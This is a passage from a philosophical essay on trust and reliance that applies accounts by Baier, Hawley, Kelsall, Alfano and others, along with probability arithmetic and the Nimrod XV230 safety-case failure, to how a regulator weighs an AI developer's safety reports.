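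Hawley's defender could say that the rescuers had another commitment, to save whoever was in most danger, and that the sailor trusted them to keep that one. This is plausible for sailors, but it makes the idea of a commitment elastic. If we can find one after the fact wherever someone feels betrayed, then commitments don't explain much about when the feeling is justified. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by getting the developer's commitments in writing before anything goes wrong.

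### Two senses of "trust"

Part of the disagreement may come from using one word for two attitudes. Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* describes a *predictive* sense of trust, which is reliance combined with a belief that things will turn out as needed. In this sense, people trust that the ice will hold their weight. Someone who forgets her work keys may also trust that a colleague will be there to let her in, because he always comes in early. If he is late that morning, he may disappoint her, but he hasn't betrayed her.

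Faulkner contrasts this with *affective* trust, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as reliance combined with an expectation that the other person ought to be dependable and will be dependable for that reason. The woman without her keys would be closer to affective trust if her colleague had promised her the night before that he would come early for her sake.

The distinction fits the way people talk, and it lets Baier's critics agree with much of what she says. A regulator that expects an accurate report because of the fines may trust the developer in the predictive sense without having the attitude Baier had in mind. But the distinction doesn't show which attitude matters in a given case. When an official writes in a file that the agency trusts a developer, later readers need to know which attitude the official meant. If it was predictive trust based on fines, the agency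 should stop trusting the developer in that sense once the fines end.

The examples so far involve trusting someone *to do* something. Philosophers call this three-place trust, because it relates a truster, a trusted person and a task. In two-place trust, one person trusts another, and in one-place trust a person is just trusting. Most philosophers treat three-place trust as basic. Hawley, for instance, defines two-place trust as relying on someone to meet whatever commitments they may have. Faulkner disagrees, partly because an infant seems to trust its mother without having a particular task in mind. *No Trust is Hybrid* (Noonan 2021) replies to Faulkner's argument. Whichever is basic, a regulator mostly needs three-place trust. It can trust a developer to report test results accurately without trusting the developer to judge whether the results are good enough.

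### Betrayed, or at least let down

Many of the arguments above use betrayal as the test for trust and leave out Baier's qualification "or at least let down". The 2017 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, included the sentence "Reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust." The current version adds "let down" in brackets.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* uses cases to argue that the omission matters. A climber drops the rope her partner is hanging from. A stranger gives someone the wrong time. An author agrees to send a journal a paper by a certain date and doesn't. Each has failed to do what someone trusted them to do, but none has betrayed anyone. The journal's editor could reasonably be annoyed, or even resentful, but would be overreacting if he felt betrayed. If the author had finished the paper and sent it to a rival journal, the editor might be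 right to feel betrayed.

To explain the difference, the paper proposes that trust is reliance within a joint enterprise. You trust someone when you do your part in something the two of you are doing together and rely on them to do theirs. A soldier with a white flag and the enemy who accepts his surrender are doing something together in a minimal sense, whereas Kant and his neighbours were not.

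Betrayal is possible only in enterprises that require loyalty, in the paper's sense of taking one side against others. If a gang's getaway driver fails to steal a fast car, she lets the gang down, but if she tells the police about the robbery, she betrays them. A passer-by who promises the gang that he will keep quiet and then goes to the police breaks their trust but doesn't betray them, because he was never a member.

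The examples of people who are let down are convincing, but loyalty doesn't seem to explain every betrayal. Kelsall thinks that a buyer could justifiably feel betrayed by a salesman who deceived him about a car, even though the salesman was never on his side and the buyer presumably knew that. "Cheated" may be a better word here, and the loyalty paper admits that intuitions about some cases are unclear. Still, deliberate deception makes it much more natural to speak of betrayal, even between strangers. A developer that hid its worst results from a regulator would be in the salesman's position. On the loyalty account, it would not have betrayed the regulator, because the regulator never asked it to take sides, but that distinction would matter to few people at the agency.

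The betrayal test also has trouble with cases where people are betrayed by someone they didn't trust. Jesus, according to the Gospels, knew that Judas would betray him. The loyalty paper handles this by separating the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. By keeping Judas among the apostles, Jesus acted in a way that relied on Judas's loyalty, even though he didn't expect it.

A better test is probably whether the source would owe anyone an explanation or an apology if it failed. This covers the author who misses a deadline and the spouse who has an affair, but excludes the shelf. However, the test can't settle which account of trust is right. People owe an explanation for failing to do something only if they were supposed to do it, so anyone who adopts the test already accepts much of what Walker and Hawley argue.

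### Trust without reliance

Most of these accounts treat trust as reliance with something added. Kelsall rejects that premise. In his main example, Sarah needs someone to look after her cat while she is away. She thinks her friends Tom and Anna are equally competent and willing, and she asks Tom because he lives closer. If trust requires reliance, Sarah trusts Tom with the cat but doesn't trust Anna. Yet if Anna felt slighted, Sarah could honestly tell her that the choice had nothing to do with trust.

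Perhaps Sarah trusts Anna only in the general way that friends trust each other, and not with the cat. Kelsall answers this objection by changing the story so that Anna is Sarah's mortal enemy, but loves cats so much that she would observe a truce and look after this one as well as Tom would. Sarah doesn't trust Anna in general, but still seems to trust her with the cat.

In another of Kelsall's examples, Organisation A regulates B, C and D, and has to treat them all alike. B and C are trustworthy but D isn't, so A imposes tight rules on all three. Kelsall says that A can still trust B and C, because it believes they would behave well without the rules. Philip Pettit has argued that trust is impossible in such cases because people who trust must accept being vulnerable. Kelsall's example at least shows that a regulator's rules can be a poor guide to what it thinks of a particular company,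 though it leaves open the larger question of whether trust can survive close checking.

Some reliance looks like trust from outside but isn't. In one example, Susan has cheated on Sam, and they decide to stay together. Sam doubts her promises but doesn't check up on her, because he thinks checking would stop their relationship from recovering. Victoria McGeer regards reliance despite such doubts as an especially substantial kind of trust. Kelsall objects that Sam would then trust Susan most just after the affair, when his doubts were greatest, whereas people usually think trust is weakest then and returns slowly. He also cites interviews with people whose partners had been unfaithful, who often said they had stayed for their family or their faith. Some described strong urges to monitor a partner's phone or whereabouts, and treated those urges as a sign of how little they trusted.

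Kelsall therefore distinguishes *trusting reliance* from *trust*. Trusting reliance is relying on someone to keep a commitment that you believe they have, which is essentially what Hawley calls trust. Trust itself is only a belief. You trust someone to do something if you believe that they would keep a commitment to do it if you relied on them to keep it. He adds that people trust others in some role, such as friend or politician, and that the role determines which motives matter. We may expect goodwill from a friend, but a politician only has to be committed to public service, for whatever reason.

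Kelsall accepts the possible objection that merely having a belief can't expose people to betrayal, and says that trusting reliance does. Trust matters because it makes people willing to rely in that way.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives the best defence of the standard view. It treats the attitude of trust as a disposition to behave in a trusting way, which people can have even when they aren't acting on it. A sleeping climber still trusts her partner. Sarah trusts Anna because she is disposed to rely on her if the need arises, and a regulator can be disposed to rely on B and C even though its rules don't let it. Sam relies on Susan without being generally disposed to. This account gives the result Kelsall wants in all of his cases and keeps reliance central, since trust is a disposition to rely.

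The paper also replies to a different example of trust without reliance. You already have enough drink for a party, but a friend who doesn't know this offers to buy some, and you let him so as not to hurt his confidence. The paper suggests that you are relying on him, because you want *him* to succeed in supplying the drinks. That seems right, but Sarah hasn't asked Anna to do anything, so the standard view needs the disposition to explain Anna's case.

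By this point the two sides agree about nearly every case, but they disagree about whether trust or reliance comes first. Kelsall borrows an argument from Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton, who point out that it makes sense to say "OK, I trust you. You can look after Tibby the cat", but not "OK, I rely on you. You can look after Tibby the cat". Trust seems to be a reason for relying on someone, whereas a disposition to rely would be a poor reason. If Tom asked Sarah why she was leaving the cat with him, it would be odd for her to answer that she tends to leave cats with him.

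People can also be disposed to rely on someone they don't trust. A climber who is about to fall would grab almost any hand, and a regulator with a thirty-day deadline might be disposed to rely on every developer that sends it a report, without trusting any of them. The loyalty paper limits the disposition to a range of situations that depends on context, and that range could exclude emergencies. But to choose the right range, we would already have to know when people rely because they trust and when they rely for some other reason. On balance, Kelsall seems right that trusting someone doesn't require relying on them, although he still has to mention reliance in his definition to say what the belief is about.

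### Fear of a fine

Kelsall's example about the three organisations suggests that his definition doesn't cover a regulator that expects honesty only because the developer is afraid of being caught. In the example, A's trust in B and C depends on what they would do without the rules. The definition itself doesn't mention fines, so it might seem to cover such a regulator. The table applies each account to a developer that reports honestly.

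| Account | What trust adds to reliance | What would show that it is missing | Could fear of a fine supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | The truster relies on the other's goodwill | The regulator counts only on habit, fear or unrelated motives | No |
| Holton | The participant stance, with a readiness to feel betrayed | A false report would only make the regulator revise its estimates | No, although a regulator could take this stance toward a frightened developer |
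| Walker | An expectation that the other will act as they should | The regulator predicts honesty but doesn't hold the developer to it | No, but fear may be the developer's motive for doing as it should |
| Jones in 1996 | Optimism about goodwill and competence, and an expectation that being counted on will move the other | The regulator reads every gap in the report in the worst light | No |
| Jones later | An expectation that the other will treat one's dependence as a compelling reason | The developer stops reporting wherever silence carries no penalty | No |
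| Hardin | An expectation that the other's interests encapsulate one's own | The developer has nothing more to gain from serving the regulator's interests | Perhaps, while the fine lasts, although Hardin mainly has in mind a wish to continue the relationship |
| Hawley | A belief that the other has a commitment | The developer never undertook to report | No, but fear may be why the developer keeps its commitment |
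| Faulkner, predictive trust | A belief that things will turn out as needed | The regulator doubts that the report is right | Yes |
| Faulkner, affective trust | An expectation that the other ought to be dependable, and will be for that reason | The regulator expects accuracy only because of the fine | No |
| *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* | A joint enterprise in which each side has a part | The two sides are pursuing separate ends | No, but a frightened developer can still do its part |
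| Kelsall | Nothing, since trust is a belief that the other would keep a commitment if one relied on them to | The regulator expects dishonesty if it removes the rules | No, if the belief is about what would happen without the rules |

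## Transitive and intransitive trust

The word "transitive" has two unrelated meanings, and both come up in discussions of trust. In grammar, a transitive verb takes an object, as in "she trusts her doctor" or "she trusts her doctor to read the scan." "She is a trusting person" has no object, and "she trusts that things will go well" has a clause where the person would be. In logic, a relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "mother of" isn't, because your mother's mother is your grandmother.

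If an official writes that her agency's trust in a developer is "intransitive", she might mean that the agency has a vague confidence with no particular task in mind, or that its trust doesn't extend to the developer's contractors. Her colleagues would need to respond quite differently to each. It would be a worse mistake to argue that trust is transitive because it takes an object, and must therefore pass from the developer to whomever the developer trusts. That argument confuses the grammatical sense of "transitive" with the logical one.

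Philosophers who discuss the grammatical contrast mostly avoid the word "transitive" and count places instead, as in "three-place trust". Alfano (2016), in *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, uses "transitive" in the logician's sense, as do computer scientists who study networks. The grammatical contrast matters to the logical question because only a relation between two things can be transitive in logic, and "A trusts B to do something" has a third element, the task. We therefore have to specify the task before we can ask whether this kind of trust passes along a chain. For example, trust to keep a secret might pass along a chain even if trust to mend a boiler doesn't.

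### Counting the places

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits H. J. N. Horsburgh with first distinguishing, in 1960, between trusting someone to do something (three-place trust) and just trusting them (two-place trust). On the majority view, trust in a person builds up from trusting them with particular tasks. De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021) report in *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”* that some writers count as many as five or six places. De Fine Licht and Brülde choose three because that form best suits their main purpose, which is to explain why people cooperate.

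Everyday examples strongly support the majority view. In Kirton's examples, people trust a midwife with a birth and a music journalist to recommend records, but wouldn't trust either with the other's task. Trust depends on a person's ability and willingness, which vary with the task.

It is harder to say what people mean by "I trust her" when they don't say what they trust her to do. Holton's description of long relationships counts against the proposal that the phrase is shorthand for a list of tasks. People who have trusted each other for years become readier to trust each other with new things, and someone who would trust a friend with his life hasn't gone through a list of emergencies. But the majority view doesn't need a list. Hawley's definition of two-place trust refers to whatever commitments a person may have, so it includes ones nobody has thought of yet. It may not cover a friend's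 help in an emergency if he had no commitment to help, though Hawley could say that friendship itself brings one.

Baier said that an account of trust must allow for infants and so mustn't depend on concepts that they lack. Faulkner argues that this requirement rules out her own starting point, trust with a task. But a baby may count on his mother for something without having a concept of it. If he settles when she picks him up and screams when a stranger does, an onlooker can say roughly what he wants from her, even though the baby can't. Even if two-place trust comes first in childhood, three-place trust may still be the better starting point for explaining what adults do.

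Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love and friendship. Hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as a relation between Antony, Cleopatra and some third thing he loves her for, and perhaps trust is the same. The encyclopedia mentions two possible replies, which are that such an explanation of love might work after all, or that trust is different. The second seems better, because "he loves her for" needs a reason, such as her wit, whereas "he trusts her to" needs a task. "Trust her to do what?" is a normal question, but "love her to do what?" makes no sense. The comparison is more persuasive for old friends, who might struggle to say what they trust each other to do and might be a little hurt by the question.

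One-place trust has defenders too. People order meals in restaurants and ask strangers the time, which they would hardly do if they thought every stranger was out to harm them. Kirton describes Lars Hertzberg's view that this general readiness to trust is more basic than trust in particular people, because small children have to believe adults about nearly everything before they can learn whom to believe about what. Karen Jones argues that terrorist attacks shake the same general trust. A regulator needs to know whether its trust is general or placed in a particular source, but it doesn't need to decide which form is basic.

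### What doesn't follow

A regulator can trust a developer to report incidents without trusting the developer. The developer might report every incident on the day it happens but design tests carelessly or mislead its investors.

The reverse inference also fails. Alfano says he might trust his spouse with almost everything but the cooking, if he knew she was a dangerously bad cook. In one of Kirton's examples, a friend insists that an incident happened at her birthday two years ago, but you are sure it was three. You don't take her word for it, but you don't think she is lying. Similarly, a regulator might trust a developer in general but reject its estimate of how often a very rare failure will occur, since almost anyone could get that wrong.

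Trusting one developer is also no reason to be confident in the industry. Even a person who trusts everyone they know may not be a trusting person. Kirton imagines a small group that feels besieged, whose members trust each other but are suspicious of everyone else.

Confidence in an industry also does not amount to trust in one of its members. De Fine Licht and Brülde quote a Swedish survey that asks how much confidence people have in the way various institutions do their work and, separately, how far people in general can be trusted. Neither answer would show whether a respondent believes the infection rates their local hospital has published. Similarly, a poll showing public confidence in AI companies would be a poor reason to accept a particular safety report.

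Finally, an official may trust *that* there will be no serious incident this year without trusting anyone, perhaps based on the record of the last five years. If she is wrong, nobody has let her down, unless someone was supposed to prevent the incident. An agency can avoid most of these mistakes by writing down whom it trusts and what it trusts them to do.

### Pilots and siblings

In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, Alfano contrasts trust with reliance. A passenger flying from New York to London relies on the pilot, who relies on the ground crew to maintain the plane. Alfano infers that the passenger relies on the ground crew too, even without realising it. He concludes that reliance is "descriptively transitive", meaning that it passes along a chain as a matter of fact. Trust isn't descriptively transitive, because you can trust someone who trusts a person you distrust, but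 Alfano thinks something has gone wrong when you do. Suppose you tell a friend your secrets, and she tells everything to her sibling, whom you distrust. Once you find out, you will stop telling her things. He therefore thinks that trust is transitive when it works as it should, even though much actual trust isn't.

Whether Alfano is right about reliance depends on the sense of the word. In Holton's sense, passengers rely on the ground crew only if they plan on the crew doing its work, and many passengers never think about the crew. Alfano is describing something closer to what Smith calls external reliance, which people can have without knowing it.

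Even that kind of dependence isn't always transitive. The pilot may rely on his sister to collect his children from school, but if she forgets, the passengers still land in London. He may also rely on a dispatcher for the weather, but if the co-pilot gets the same information from somewhere else, the flight can do without the dispatcher. So Alfano's claim needs a qualification. You depend on the ground crew for your flight because the pilot needs their work *for that flight* and has no substitute for it.

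With that change, the claim is right and useful. A regulator that approves a model based on a developer's report depends on the people who graded the model's answers, even if it has never heard of them. If it learns about them and keeps using the report, it also relies on them in Holton's sense.

The claim about trust has more serious problems. You may trust your dentist with your teeth while she trusts an accountant with her taxes, and you make no mistake if you don't trust the accountant with anything. Alfano's longer paper deals with this by fixing a "field of trust", which is roughly the thing or activity that the truster cares about. But there are counterexamples even when the field stays the same.

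Suppose a regulator trusts a chemist to analyse some samples accurately. The chemist trusts a colleague to analyse half of them, and the colleague makes up his results. The regulator was right to trust the chemist's own work, but it would have been wrong to trust the colleague's. Alfano argues that people who are competent at something tend to be good at judging who else is, as pianists are better than the average person at judging pianists. That is plausible, and the chemist would probably notice if her colleague couldn't use the equipment. But her skill in chemistry doesn't help her judge his honesty, and a dishonest colleague who knows a lot of chemistry will invent more believable results.

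Alfano also argues that a sensible person who wishes you well will not put you in the hands of someone they expect to betray you. This is true, but the chemist does not expect her colleague to betray anyone. Alfano accepts that people misjudge whom to trust, and he claims only that her trust gives others a *pro tanto* reason to trust the colleague, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. This claim seems right, provided she has some ability to judge people.

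The stronger ideal can fail even when no one's trust is faulty, so it can't be defended by saying that the chemist's own trust was. Suppose you trust your sister to look after your children on Saturdays, and she trusts a neighbour to look after hers on Sundays. Everyone is competent and honest. But the neighbour has never agreed to look after your children, so it would be a mistake for you to count on her, and nothing has gone wrong if you don't. If trust involves a belief about someone's commitments, as Hawley thinks, then it will often not extend beyond the person to whom the commitment was owed. The graders in the regulator's case may have promised the developer that they would work accurately and keep the results confidential. If so, the developer can trust them to do both, but the regulator can't trust them to disclose a result that the developer left out, because they have promised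 not to.

Alfano's ideal suits the small groups he has in mind, of three to fifteen people who know each other and wish each other well. It suits regulators badly, especially since he thinks trust should also be mutual. If a regulator trusts two rival companies, then by his standard each company should trust the regulator in return and so, by transitivity, trust the other company. But a company's refusal to trust its rival with trade secrets doesn't show that the regulator's trust is defective. Alfano accepts that trust can be one-sided, as a client's trust in a therapist often is, but says that such trust isn't working as it should. It isn't clear what would improve if the therapist also confided in her clients.

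### When trust does pass on

Alfano's longer paper has a more useful idea, vicarious trust. You vicariously trust someone in a field if you trust an intermediary in that field, the intermediary trusts that person in it, and you trust the intermediary's judgement about who is trustworthy in it. The last condition addresses the chemist example. Alfano adds that if you got to know the person yourself, you would continue to trust them.

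When trust in an intermediary does not extend to the people they rely on, the intermediary can lose trust as well. Suppose your boss gives you a job, and you pass part of it to a subcontractor she distrusts. If she finds out, she will probably stop trusting you with the job, and she may also doubt your judgement about other things.

The babysitting case suggests another condition, that the person at the end of the chain has a commitment that covers you. For those who follow Baier, goodwill toward you would be enough. A regulator can sometimes get such a commitment by asking the graders to sign a statement addressed to the regulator.

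Otherwise, the intermediary can vouch for the person, which in Alfano's sense means becoming accountable if that person fails. Alfano treats vouching as a reason to extend trust, but it can also make trust unnecessary. If a builder vouches for an electrician, the homeowner doesn't need an opinion about the electrician, because she will call the builder if the lights don't work. She trusts the builder and relies on the electrician. A developer can also vouch for its graders, which gives the regulator someone to hold responsible but isn't much evidence that the grading was right.

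Alfano also recommends that the people you trust be connected to each other. He contrasts this with a "star network", in which everyone deals only with a central person. He cites research that links such networks with financial fraud, academic fraud and sexual abuse, and notes that the victims of a predator at the centre can't compare experiences. A developer is at the centre of a star if its graders, contractors and auditor talk only to it. Letting the auditor speak to the graders would take little effort, and it could help even if they didn't trust each other.

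### Trust between computers

Computer scientists have to be explicit about whether trust is transitive, because software needs a rule for when to accept an unknown party. Alfano mentions work by Kramer, Goré and Okamoto that models trust between computers as an equivalence relation, meaning that it is transitive and mutual and that each computer trusts itself. This sorts computers into groups whose members all trust each other. The groups are easy to manage, but a single link between two of them merges them, and a corrupt machine in either then endangers both.

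The "Web of Trust", by contrast, is a way of checking encryption keys through other people's signatures. Suppose Alice wants to send Carol a secret message and has found a key that is supposed to be Carol's. Bob has signed the key to confirm that it is. If Alice trusts Bob's signatures, she can accept the key without having met Carol. PGP, the encryption program that made the idea popular, separates the question of whether a key belongs to Carol from the question of whether Carol is careful about signing other people's keys. Alice can be certain about the key and still ignore every signature Carol makes, in which case the chain ends with Carol. This is the same point as Alfano's condition about the intermediary's judgement.

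Other models use numbers. Members of a network score those they have dealt with from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the scores along a path. If Alice gives Bob 0.8 and Bob gives Carol 0.5, Alice's score for Carol is 0.4. Where several paths lead to Carol, the software has to combine them, for instance by giving more weight to the people Alice trusts most. It makes sense for scores to fall with distance, but if Alice gave Bob 0.8 for delivering parcels on time, the product means very little, because that score doesn't measure how well Bob judges Carol.

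Burgess and Bergstra (2009), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, make a more basic objection. They interpret trust as an expectation that someone will keep their promises, and "promises are not transitive". Suppose a manufacturer promises a shop that it will replace faulty batteries, and the shop makes the same promise to a customer. The manufacturer has promised the customer nothing, so if the shop closes, she may have no one to replace her batteries. Burgess and Bergstra think the Web of Trust fits badly with promises because it doesn't specify what anyone trusts anyone else to do. On their account, an expectation can pass down a chain only if the members make further promises about whose information they will trust and use. Each member whom the information concerns requires a different type of promise.

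That takes a lot of record-keeping. A simple score is probably good enough when the worst outcome is a late parcel, but the extra work seems worthwhile for a regulator, which has more at stake and far fewer sources to track.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a regulator reads an auditor's report on data that a developer collected from a safety test. Let the test be sound if it detects the danger it is meant to detect, the data sound if they are accurate and complete, and the auditor sound if she reads them competently and reports honestly. If each is sound with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then the probability that all three are sound is

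0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

This is the probability that nothing is wrong with the regulator's evidence, not the probability that the model is safe, since a model can be safe even if the test was useless. It is lower than many people would guess from three links that are each 90% likely to be sound. If the regulator relied only on evidence that was at least 85% likely to be sound, each link would meet that threshold but the whole chain would not. So dependence passes along the chain, but a chain of sufficiently reliable links may not be reliable enough itself. With seven links that are each 90% likely to be sound, at least one would probably be faulty.

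Now suppose the regulator hires a second, independent auditor, and that one sound auditor is enough. The probability that at least one of them is sound is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, which raises the total to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.80. A third auditor adds less than 0.01. With *n* auditors the total is

0.81 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ),

and this never reaches 0.81, because every auditor is reading the same data from the same test. The regulator would do better to spend the money on new data or a new test. The table assumes throughout that each part is sound with probability 0.9 and that one sound version of anything duplicated is enough.

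| What the regulator has | Probability that the evidence is sound |
|---|---|
| One test, one set of data, one auditor | 0.73 |
| The same test and data, two auditors | 0.80 |
| The same test and data, any number of auditors | Below 0.81 |
| The same test run twice, each time with new data and a different auditor | 0.87 |
| Two different tests, each with its own data and auditor | 0.93 |

These figures are optimistic in some ways. One sound auditor is enough only if the regulator can tell which one it is when the two disagree, or stops whenever either objects. The auditors might also make the same mistakes, for instance because they use the same checklist. If the second auditor fails whenever the first does, the total stays at 0.729. The figure for the original chain also assumes that the links fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the probability that all three are sound could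 be as high as 0.9, and if no two ever fail together, it is 0.7.

In another way, the figures are too pessimistic, because they assume that auditors can't tell when the data are bad. If an auditor noticed half of all bad data sets, about 95% of the ones she passed would be sound, instead of 90%, and the ceiling would rise. How much she notices depends on what the developer lets her see, which is a central problem in auditing AI companies.

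### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the wider causes. Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The design flaws responsible had been in the aircraft for years.

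The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that is supposed to argue from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Between 2001 and 2005, the contractor, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. A reader of the finished document could have thought that three separate bodies had each concluded that the aircraft was safe.

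BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At meetings in 2004 it gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

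So two of the organisations signed on the basis of BAE's work, which BAE knew was incomplete. Their signatures added almost nothing, like those of a second and third auditor who copy the first. The ceiling of 0.81 does not excuse them, because it applies to auditors who can't see that anything is wrong with the data, and a careful reader here would presumably have noticed the open hazards. The ministry could reasonably trust QinetiQ to read the reports, since checking BAE's work was part of QinetiQ's role. QinetiQ's confidence in BAE, whatever the reason for it, was no substitute for reading them.

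The three organisations' mistakes weren't independent either. According to the same summary, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An adviser who shares the contractor's assumption will tend to miss the same things, even if the two companies have no other connection.

The ministry also had a source of evidence independent of BAE in the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that none of those at its home base helped draw up the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. Like Alfano's passengers, they depended for their safety on the work of people they had never thought about, but they also knew more than anyone about how the aircraft behaved in use. In November 2004, a duct of the same kind ruptured on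 another Nimrod, which the inquiry thought should have been a wake-up call.

A longer safety case wouldn't have solved the problem. *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing systems for certification, argues that no evaluator would have the resources to find all the flaws in a safety case that fully covered every source of failure. It adds that the Nimrod's safety case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from ignition sources.

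Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry and the armed services write these documents themselves, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators. Writing them in-house removes a link from the chain, and involving the maintainers adds evidence that the manufacturer hasn't filtered. This alone wouldn't have corrected the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which people inside the ministry held too. After the inquiry, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's own procurement body, describes as providing independent regulation and oversight.

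## Taking a report on trust and using it as evidence

The Nimrod project team went by what BAE led it to believe, although BAE's own reports were evidence against that belief. Philosophers disagree about whether taking someone's word is just another way of using evidence or gives people a different kind of reason to believe.

### Evidence and assurance

A report is evidence for its conclusion if someone would be more likely to write it when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence, whatever the writer intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it. A regulator can treat a developer's report the same way by asking how often a developer with this much to gain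 would send such a report about a dangerous model.

According to the *assurance view*, telling people something can also give them a reason to believe it that isn't evidence. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran 2005) argues that a speaker's words give you a reason to believe what she tells you because she openly takes responsibility for its truth. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) describes telling as an invitation. If a speaker tells you that it is noon, she intends you to get a reason to believe it just by recognising what she is doing. Understanding her makes the reason available to you, but you acquire it only if you accept her invitation and trust her.

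Hinchman supports this by pointing to how people react when someone declines the invitation. If you obviously need to know the time and a woman tells you it is noon, you slight her if you treat her answer as no reason at all to believe it. You haven't necessarily slighted her if you only overheard her telling someone else, or if you doubt her watch because you saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Similarly, a regulator that doubts a developer's test can reject the result without refusing to take the developer's word.

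Speakers can also make a claim without inviting trust. In one of Hinchman's examples, someone says that the Liar Paradox is much older than St Paul, but tells you not to take his word for it and names an ancient book where you can check. A developer does something similar if it publishes all its test transcripts and lets the regulator draw its own conclusions, but if it sends only its conclusion, it is asking the regulator to take its word for it.

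The difference matters when someone challenges the belief. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, imagines that Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries aren't in the library. If someone asks the friend how he knows, he can say that Frost told him, and Frost then has to justify the claim. If the friend had treated Frost's remark as evidence, he would have had to defend his own inference from it.

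A regulator is badly placed to pass questions on like this. If a minister asks why it approved a model that turned out to be dangerous, "the developer told us it was safe" may explain the mistake but doesn't excuse it, because the regulator's job is to judge what developers say.

### Whether an assurance needs a reliable source

Anyone can take responsibility for a false claim, and *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* describes the resulting problem as a dilemma. If an assurance is enough to give people a reason to believe something, then an unreliable speaker can create such reasons out of nothing. If the speaker must also be reliable, then the reliability seems to provide the whole reason, making the assurance redundant.

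Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, grants that accepting a speaker's invitation to trust her gives you a reason to trust her, just as accepting a dinner invitation gives you a reason to go. But he thinks it is the wrong kind of reason. If somebody credibly threatened to hurt you for trusting the speaker, the threat could outweigh your reason to trust her without bearing on whether what she said was true.

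Schmitt also argues that a speaker's offer to accept the consequences of being wrong is not in itself a reason to believe her. Suppose a developer flipped a coin to decide whether to call its model safe, and promised to pay for any damage if the coin was wrong. The promise wouldn't make the model any more likely to be safe, even if it was worth a lot of money.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a related objection with a story in which Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with an intern, while Earl secretly listens in. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben, including how reliable he is. Ben gave his assurance only to Kate, but it is hard to see why she should be more justified than Earl in believing what Ben said.

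A defender of the assurance view can say that if the story is false, Kate has a special complaint against Ben. Schmitt accepts this but denies that it makes the story any more likely to be true, and he seems right. If a journalist obtains a developer's report to the regulator and knows as much about the developer as the regulator does, she has as much reason as the regulator to believe the model is safe, even if the developer owes an explanation only to the regulator.

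Moran replies to this kind of worry by separating having a reason from having a good one. On Schmitt's reading of him, the speaker's assurance makes her words a reason to believe, but whether the reason is good depends on things like whether she was sincere and careful. This avoids the absurd result that a liar's assurance is a good reason to believe a lie. But the regulator needs good reasons, so it still has to ask whether the developer was sincere and careful.

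In a later reply, *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, Hinchman (2017) agrees that both kinds of reason depend on the speaker's reliability, but says they do so in different ways. In his example, a hiker is looking for his campsite, and a wilderness guide despises him and would never help him. Through binoculars, he reads her lips as she mutters that the campsite is to the north. He is using her words as evidence, so he needs to be right about what makes her reliable. Suppose he thinks guides find campsites by smelling the smoke, but this one has a sinus infection and is using her excellent eyesight. Then he is right about her reliability only by luck, and Hinchman concludes that he had no real reason to believe her. If she had looked him in the eye and told him where the campsite was, his mistake about her methods wouldn't have mattered.

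Hinchman adds in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that trusting a speaker doesn't require positive evidence that she is reliable. It is enough to be sensitive to signs that she isn't, so that you would stop relying on her if you noticed any.

This is a good description of how people take directions from strangers. It also suggests that trust might let people learn from reliable speakers even when they couldn't have shown them to be reliable. But this works only if the warning signs would reach the listener, and a developer hiding a bad result probably controls most of those signs too.

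Nickel gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean who based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and students who had no part in the fraud believed him, and he seemed credible because he was experienced, had published in scientific journals and had a reputation to protect. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, reasonable reliance on testimony requires substantial independent checks. He accepts that these checks would greatly reduce the role of assurances.

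An assurance can still be useful to someone who thinks only evidence matters, because speakers who know they may be held responsible for what they say have a reason to be careful. A declaration signed by a developer's chief executive is therefore some evidence that the report is true, provided that the executive would face consequences for signing a false one.

Hinchman also thinks that a speaker who gives an assurance takes responsibility for meeting the listener's needs, which is harder to explain in terms of evidence. Nickel gives the example of Henrik, who wants to know whether some leftovers are still edible. If a brain scanner showed him that his friend Serena believes they are, that might not be enough, because he has recently had food poisoning and his standards are stricter than hers. But if Serena *tells* him they are edible, and takes proper care in doing so, she will already have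 allowed for his standards. A regulator that takes a report on trust similarly counts on the developer to have considered how sure the regulator needs to be.

### Machery's batters

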